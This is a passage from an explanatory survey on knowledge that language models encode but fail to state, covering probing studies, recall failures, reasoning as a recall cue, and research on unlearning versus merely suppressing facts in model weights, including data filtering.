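These cases limit how much repeated sampling can improve accuracy. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the samples had always included the true answer.

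### Rival explanations

The probe was trained on about 2,000 labelled questions, while the output-based scores involved no training. Gekhman and colleagues kept the test facts out of the training set, so the probe could not have memorised them. It could still have learned what correct answers tend to look like, for example that they are more specific. It would be fairer to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the output probabilities using the same labels.

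A preference for answers that the model is likely to generate cannot explain the probe's success on the 9%. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe mostly on questions that the model got right, using its top answer as the correct example and a random wrong sample as the incorrect one. A probe with that preference could do well on these pairs, but in the 9% the preference would count against the correct answer, because the model never generated it.

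The definition also requires the probe to beat every possible output-based score, but the experiment compared it with only three. Taken literally, this requirement may be impossible to meet. Hu and colleagues showed that a standard language model's output probabilities almost surely identify its whole prompt. Someone with those probabilities, the weights and unlimited computing power could work out the question and the candidate answer, recompute the hidden state and apply the probe. So "hidden" can only mean hidden from particular, limited ways of reading the output.

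Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, come closest to a rebuttal. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's "YES" and "NO" logits also separated them, with an AUC of 0.89. That difference tended to be larger for valid conclusions but was positive for all of them, so the answer never changed. Moving the threshold for answering "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's AUC was only 0.008 higher than that of the logit difference.

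This explanation does not carry over directly to *Inside-Out*. K depends only on how a score orders the answers to one question, so a bad threshold cannot lower it. In addition, Villuri and colleagues used artificial logic and maze problems, not stored facts. Their other warning is more relevant. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten features of the visible text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. The answers in *Inside-Out* are short names, which offer fewer such clues.

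A more basic limit is that ranking an answer is easier than recalling it. The probe reads a hidden state that the model computes after processing the candidate answer, and the words "Volvo Buses" may bring facts about that company into the activations when the question alone would not. In the 9% of cases, the fact may therefore never have reached the activations while the model was generating its own answers. *Inside-Out* gives good evidence that the weights hold more than the answers show, but it does not establish whether the model fails to bring the fact into its activations or fails to state it once it is there.

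*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) identifies errors that clearly belong to the last step. It adds up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer when the model commits to an answer. If "NYC", "New York City" and "the city of New York" each have a probability of 20% and "Boston" has 40%, the model's top choice is "Boston", although New York has 60% in total. In a substantial fraction of errors by models trained to follow instructions, the right answer had a non-trivial share of the probability. Such errors were more common in larger models.

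### Encoded but not recalled

Outsiders cannot run probes on the leading commercial models, whose weights are secret. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, therefore classified facts by the models' answers alone. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested each in two ways:

- A model *encodes* a fact if it can supply it at the end of the original passage, or answer a question that follows the passage. The passage stops before the answer, and success in either task is enough.
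- A model *knows* a fact if it correctly answers all four of a set of questions without the passage. Two ask for the item that comes second in the source, and two ask for the item that comes first.

A model passes a test if more than half of its gradable answers, out of eight attempts, are right. Calderon and colleagues measured encoding without reasoning and knowledge both with and without it. This gives five profiles:

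| Profile | Encoded? | Known? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes, without reasoning |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | Only with reasoning |
| Inference without encoding | No | Only with reasoning |

Across 13 models, encoding improved much more with size than recall did. In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, but recall failures became more common. The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall between a quarter and a third. Even with reasoning, they could not recall 11% to 12%. The tests date from February 2026, and newer models may do better.

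Rare facts were encoded almost as often as popular ones but were much harder to recall. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and 99.5% from the most visited. It directly recalled 63.3% of the encoded facts from the least visited pages and 84.6% of those from the most visited. This fits the experiments with invented biographies, since popular facts appear in more varied text.

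Part of the overall gap between encoding and knowledge comes from their definitions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, with or without the passage, it would pass at least one of the two encoding tests 99% of the time but all four knowledge tests only 66% of the time. In practice, results on questions about the same fact are probably correlated, which would make this effect smaller.

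The study also assumes that every model's training data included Wikipedia, which is very likely. But *LUMOS* (2026) points out that research on model knowledge, whether it uses outputs or internal states, rarely checks what the training data contained.

Calderon and colleagues argue that the reversal curse is also a failure of recall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source and 74% when the question reversed that order. When the questions offered four options, the reversed ones were no harder for any model and were easier for nine. The researchers take this as a sign that models store the association in both directions. But multiple choice may let a model avoid recalling the fact in reverse, because a model that sees "Oasis" among the options can use the association from Oasis to the Boardwalk, which is the direction it learned.

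### Reasoning and cues

When Calderon and colleagues tested models with built-in reasoning, written reasoning let the models recover 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts that were not encoded. The definitions do not distort this comparison much, because the questions are the same with and without reasoning.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, compared answers from the same models with reasoning switched on and off. When the models had up to 100 attempts per question, reasoning consistently raised the chance of at least one correct answer, and in some cases nearly doubled it. It is not obvious why reasoning should help, because most of the questions need no intermediate steps. Reasoning did not help more on questions labelled as complex than on simple ones.

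They found two causes, the first of which is extra computation. When they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Using the phrase only once helped less. Lengthening the filler stopped helping after a point, and filler never fully matched real reasoning.

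The second cause is that related facts act as cues. With reasoning off, the model gave a wrong name when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, but with reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one. The researchers then removed the statement that gave away the answer, switched reasoning off and put the remaining facts in the prompt. The model answered correctly, which it did not do when given meaningless text of similar length. Across all the questions, lists of recalled facts provided most of the benefit of reasoning.

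False facts in the model's reasoning are associated with wrong answers. On the first set of questions, 41.4% of answers were correct when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On the second set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of the difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

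*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models do not, by default, reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. An explicit instruction to think step by step improved their recall, although they don't need this instruction for mathematics. Reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers also improved recall.

A cue can be as small as one token. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. When the answer was longer than one token, this corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors on English questions. The cue corrected about two-thirds of errors when the correct first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, and under a third when it had ranked below the top thousand.

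But the token also gives away part of the answer. Someone who knows that an Olympic host city begins with "P" may guess Paris. To control for this, Sok and colleagues compared the correct first token with a wrong one that fit the same type of answer and to which the model had given about the same probability. In the four models tested, confidence in the continuation was higher after the correct token in 60% to 67% of cases, where chance would be 50%. This is evidence of stored knowledge, but it also suggests that guessing contributed to many of the corrected answers.

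The effect is also hard to exploit without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters and choose the continuation it scored highest. At least one continuation was correct for two-thirds of the questions, but accuracy improved only about as much as with a standard search method, because the model usually scored its original wrong answer above the correct one.

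## Removing information from weights versus hiding it from outputs

A model's failure to state a fact is only weak evidence that its weights no longer store it. This matters when a person asks a company to delete their data, or when a developer wants to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Retraining from scratch without the data would remove the information, but it is usually too expensive, so researchers look for ways to edit the trained network instead. Some edits change only the output. For example, deleting the row for 9 from a digit classifier's output matrix stops the network from ever answering "9" but leaves all its other weights unchanged.

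### A definition of forgetting

Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, compare the edited network with one that never saw the data. Split the training set D into D_f, the examples to forget, and D_r, the examples to retain. A scrubbing procedure S changes the trained weights w to S(w). An observer then computes some readout f from the weights, such as the network's error on the deleted examples. Scrubbing succeeds for that readout if

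KL(P(f(S(w))|D) ‖ P(f(S₀(w))|D_r)) = 0.

The first distribution comes from training on all of D and then scrubbing. The second comes from training only on the retained examples and then applying S₀, which can be any procedure that does not depend on D_f. If S₀ could depend on D_f, it could retrain the network on all of D, and leaving the weights untouched would count as forgetting.

A well-scrubbed network can still classify the deleted examples correctly. In one experiment, a network retrained without 100 photographs of a celebrity still recognised about 85% of them, because it had seen other photographs of the same person. Getting all 100 wrong would make the deleted photographs stand out. Setting every weight to zero also satisfies the definition, but it erases everything the network learned. Golatkar and colleagues therefore minimise the loss on the retained data plus λ times the KL divergence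 between the two distributions of weights, where a larger λ makes the forgetting more thorough.

### Why outputs can reveal less than weights

An observer who has the weights can compute any readout, whereas a customer of an online service sees only outputs. Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020), in *Forgetting Outside the Box*, compare the two situations. Let y be some fact about the deleted data, such as who appears in a photograph, and let o be the network's outputs for a list of queries. Treat D_f as random and D_r as constant. Then y can affect the scrubbed weights only through D_f, and D_f can affect the outputs only through the scrubbed weights:

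y → D_f → S(w) → o.

Applying the data processing inequality to y → D_f → o, and then to D_f → S(w) → o, gives

I(y;o) ≤ I(D_f;o) ≤ I(D_f;S(w)).

What an observer recovers from the outputs is at most the information that the outputs contain about the deleted data, which is at most the information that the weights contain about it. (The second step assumes that the observer chose the queries without already knowing D_f.)

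The middle term can be far below the last one because many settings of the weights give the same outputs. In the shape-and-colour network, the colour weight w₂ never affects the logit. If a faulty training program sets the sign of w₂ according to the label of one deleted example, the weights contain 1 bit about that example, but the outputs contain none, however many queries the observer makes.

Large networks have a similar freedom in a great many directions. To put numbers on it, suppose scrubbing adds Gaussian noise with covariance Σ, and compare the result with a retrained network that has the same noise. Let Δw be the remaining difference between their weights and Δf the difference between their outputs. For small noise, the bounds are averages of

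½ Δwᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δw for the weights, and ½ Δfᵀ (JΣJᵀ)⁻¹ Δf for the outputs,

where J contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. The first expression adds up contributions from every weight, and the second from every output to every query.

For example, if each of a million weights differs from its retrained value by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, the bound for the weights is ½ × 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 5,000 nats. If the differences have random signs, they mostly cancel in any one output, which contributes only about 0.005 nats. A query with ten outputs then reveals at most about 0.05 nats, and a thousand such queries reveal at most about 50.

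This advantage depends on the queries. If all million weight differences pushed one output the same way, each in proportion to the output's sensitivity to that weight, that single output could have a bound of 5,000 nats. Golatkar and colleagues found experimentally that querying a network with the deleted images gave a higher bound than querying it with other images. They leave open whether an observer with unlimited queries could always work out the weights. An observer could not do so for the shape-and-colour network, because no query reveals w₂.

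### Two ways to scrub a network

The 2019 method starts from an idealised case in which the loss on the retained data is quadratic. With gradient g and curvature H at the current weights, the single step w − H⁻¹g then reaches the minimum, where training without the deleted data would have ended. For deep networks, Golatkar and colleagues could not approximate H well enough to take this step, so they skipped it and only added noise to the weights. The noise has covariance proportional to F^(−1/2), where F is the Fisher information of the weights, computed on the retained data. This adds little noise to weights that matter for the retained data and a lot to weights that mattered only for the deleted data. The method works poorly if retraining without the deleted data would give weights far from the current ones, because the noise has to cover that distance.

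The 2020 method calculates the weights that retraining would produce. It assumes that training starts from a pretrained network and changes the weights only slightly, so that the outputs are roughly linear in the weights. With squared error, training then becomes linear regression, and the method can solve for the final weights with and without the deleted data.

Suppose two weights start at 0. The output is w₁ for the retained example, whose target is 2, and w₁ + w₂ for the deleted example, whose target is 5. Training on both gives w = (2, 3), while training on the retained example alone gives (2, 0). The correct shift is therefore (0, −3), which leaves the retained prediction at 2 and changes the deleted one from 5 to 2. In general, the shift moves the weights only in directions that leave every retained prediction unchanged. The formula as printed has a sign error and would give (2, 10)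 here. The method then adds a little noise with covariance λF⁻¹ to cover errors in the linear approximation.

### Relearning time

The 2019 experiments used small image classifiers. The table gives results for photographs of ten celebrities. The researchers deleted either 100 pictures of one person or all of that person's pictures.

| Treatment | Error on 100 deleted pictures | Test error after deleting 100 | Error on a deleted person |
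|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Retraining without the data (the target) | 15.3% | 10.3% | 100% |
| Further training on retained data | 0% | 10.2% | 0% |
| Training to raise the loss on deleted data | 0% | 10.0% | 100% |
| Training on random labels for deleted data | 6.0% | 12.0% | 90.2% |
| Deleting the person's row in the output classifier | 100% | 18.2% | 100% |
| Fisher-shaped noise | 8.0% | 14.5% | 100% |

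Deleting one row of the output classifier does as well as retraining on the measure in the last column. To test whether information remained in the weights, Golatkar and colleagues measured relearning time, the number of passes through the data that a scrubbed network needs before its loss on the deleted examples falls below a threshold. The networks in the four middle rows relearned the deleted data quickly, which suggests that much of the information was still in their weights. Adding noise made relearning take longer, closer to the time for a network that had never seen the data.

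Training on random labels also made the network's predictions unusually uncertain for the pictures it was supposed to forget, which could help an observer identify them.

The noise method gives an upper bound on the remaining information, but the bound was too loose to guarantee much. It was about 3,300 nats for the 100 deleted faces and 33,000 nats for 100 deleted CIFAR-10 pictures, while the labels of 100 pictures in ten classes contain only 230 nats.

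In the 2020 experiments, the linearised method did better than noise alone. It brought relearning time closer to that of a retrained network, and an attack that used the outputs to guess whether a picture had been in the training set did no better than on a retrained network. But the classifiers were trained on only 500 images, of which the researchers deleted 25. The method did not scale, because the memory it needs grows with the square of the number of retained examples. The definition and the relearning test have remained in use more than the methods have.

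### Unlearning facts in a language model

For language models, this problem is usually called unlearning. *K-Bench*, a benchmark from September 2026, separates methods that update the weights from methods that intervene while the model runs, for example by editing activations or filtering text. *K-Bench* notes that runtime methods may suppress outputs while leaving the underlying representation intact. These methods cannot lower the last term of the inequality because they do not change the weights.

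Methods that do update the weights may still only hide a fact. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by mutual information. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. Let Y be the answer and U(θ) the model's weights after unlearning. The fact is gone only if

I(U(θ);Y) = 0,

so that the weights would have come out no differently if the true answer had been 1949. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could guess from other knowledge.

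One cannot compute this quantity for a large model, but one can test for it:

1. Collect facts that are independent of one another, so that knowing some does not help in guessing the rest.
2. Apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. Retrain the model on four-fifths of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining fifth.

The retraining does not teach the model the held-out facts. If the model answers questions about them correctly afterward, the information must have come from the weights, and the unlearning method had only made it harder to reach.

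Deeb and Roger tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. One raises the loss on the unwanted text, one scrambles the activations it produces, and one trains on wrong answers. The facts included the years of historical events and the answers to questions that serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. For facts learned in pretraining, the same retraining returned accuracy on the held-out fifth to at least 88% of the original model's accuracy. The unlearning in these tests was mild enough that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on other material. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On historical dates, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when unlearning had ruined the model's other knowledge.

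By contrast, for invented birth years that the researchers had added by fine-tuning, two of the three methods gave a recovery rate below 35%. This is close to the 25% expected after complete removal, since a model guessing among four options would be right a quarter of the time. Tests on newly taught facts can therefore make an unlearning method seem more effective than it would be on facts from pretraining.

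Retraining on some facts might not uncover the others if an unlearning method hid each fact in a separate part of the network. To measure how well retraining detects selective hiding, Deeb and Roger taught a model invented birth years by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. This left the facts in the first half. Accuracy on them fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining brought it back to 83%. With four equally likely options, 83% accuracy requires at least 1.07 of the 2 bits of information in each answer.

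Two unlearning methods can also produce models that give the same answers but retain different amounts of recoverable knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares checkpoints with nearly identical accuracy on the unwanted facts, some made with an addition to the unlearning method and some without. After retraining, those made with the addition recovered less of the knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey, classes most gradient-based methods as behavioural suppression and reserves "true forgetting" for models that behave like ones trained from scratch without the data.

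### Retained facts or general skill

A model may relearn deleted information quickly because it is good at learning in general. For example, strong general knowledge of biology would help a model pick up a deleted biology topic faster, even if no trace of the deleted text remained. As Deeb and Roger point out, relearning time alone is therefore weak evidence that the information was still in the weights, because nobody knows how long a model without it would have taken.

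The recovery test itself might also supply the answers. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, trained Phi-1.5, a small language model, on multiple-choice questions about invented authors. Its accuracy rose significantly on questions held out from training, even though the model predates the invented authors, so the benchmark must contain regularities that help a model guess.

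Feng and colleagues raise a similar concern about tests that search for text that makes a model answer correctly. The text itself could supply the answers, since 100 tokens can hold about 1,500 bits, roughly what they estimate is needed to convey the recovered answers. But this capacity doesn't show that the text contains them. By the data processing inequality, a text found using a few example questions and a model can't contain more information about the other answers than those examples and that model do. The concern is serious when the search also uses a model that still contains the facts. In their demonstration, the researchers searched using a model that had memorised the test, and the resulting text raised the accuracy of a different copy from 39.9% to 53.8%.

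The answer format also affects the score. In one such test, an unlearned model scored 53.9% when it had to pick a letter but 26.3% when the researchers judged its written answers.

The best control is to run the same test on a model that never had the information. Deeb and Roger did this for the invented birth years. A model that had never learned them was retrained on some and reached at most 31.2% accuracy on the rest, or about 0.01 bits per answer. They could not run this control for facts from pretraining, where some of the recovered accuracy may come from regularities in the questions.

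In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) used image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. They applied various unlearning methods to unusual pictures of aeroplanes, which reduced accuracy on those pictures to about 50%. When they then trained the networks further on only the retained pictures, accuracy on the deleted ones rose to nearly 100% for many methods. A network retrained from scratch without the deleted pictures stayed at 50% after the same further training, so general skill and new information can't explain the difference. The contrast did not appear with typical pictures, because a network can classify those correctly without having seen them.

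In these experiments, the networks that best resisted recovery had weights far from the original ones. But distance is an imperfect guide, because rescaling a ReLU network's layers can increase it without removing any information. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes instead measuring whether the changes affect the weights that matter for the deleted data and leave those that matter for the remaining data unchanged.

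### Same outputs, different weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) separated outputs from weights most directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a language model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and a second model, the oracle, on the English text alone. They then trained two students to reproduce the oracle's output probabilities on both languages. One student started from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both students' outputs matched the oracle's almost perfectly after training.

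When the researchers then trained all three models on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. The student that started from random weights learned at about the oracle's speed. The two students had nearly the same outputs, so the difference must come from what remained in the weights. In terms of the inequality, training a model to behave as if it had never seen the data can bring the middle term close to zero while leaving the last term large. The result concerns a whole language in a very small model, so it does not show how much of any particular fact survives.

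To make unlearning harder to reverse, Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning methods to a model and then trained a randomly initialised network to imitate its outputs. The new network kept the wanted abilities and relearned the unwanted ones much more slowly. Starting from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model instead saves computing. More randomness makes relearning slower but takes more computing to repair. At its strongest setting, this cheaper method matched the resistance to relearning of a model trained on perfectly filtered data, with 60% to 80% of the computing.

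### Models that never saw the data

Filtering information out of the training data avoids the need to remove it from the weights later. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of documents without visibly reducing unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of the missing material, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

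Further training on harmless text is a better test of whether the knowledge was still in the weights. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on ordinary encyclopedia articles, models that had seen the biological material and then had it suppressed soon regained the ability to answer questions about it, while the filtered models did not improve. Articles on other subjects could hardly have taught the missing facts, so the suppressed models must have kept them in their weights.

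The filtered models could still answer questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. They had the general skill to understand the material but lacked the facts, which that skill alone cannot restore. Filtering therefore limits what the weights contribute, but the activations can still contain the information when the prompt includes it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied how this changes with size, using medicine as the unwanted subject and models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared filtering with the activation-scrambling method that Deeb and Roger had tested, and measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with an unfiltered model. At the largest size, the unlearned model needed one-thirteenth as many tokens as a model trained with every recognised medical token removed.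 The unlearned model started with a much higher loss on medical text, but its loss dropped almost at once, while the filtered models' loss fell gradually.

The size of the gap depends on how thorough the filter is. A filter that removes whole documents leaves medical passages in documents about other subjects, and a model filtered this way needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as the unlearned model. A filtered model is a good baseline only if its training data lacked the information.

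Rathi and Radford also trained linear probes on the filtered models. The probes could tell medical tokens from other tokens almost as well as probes on an unfiltered model, but they did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A probe's ability to recognise a deleted subject in the activations is therefore poor evidence that the weights still hold facts about it.
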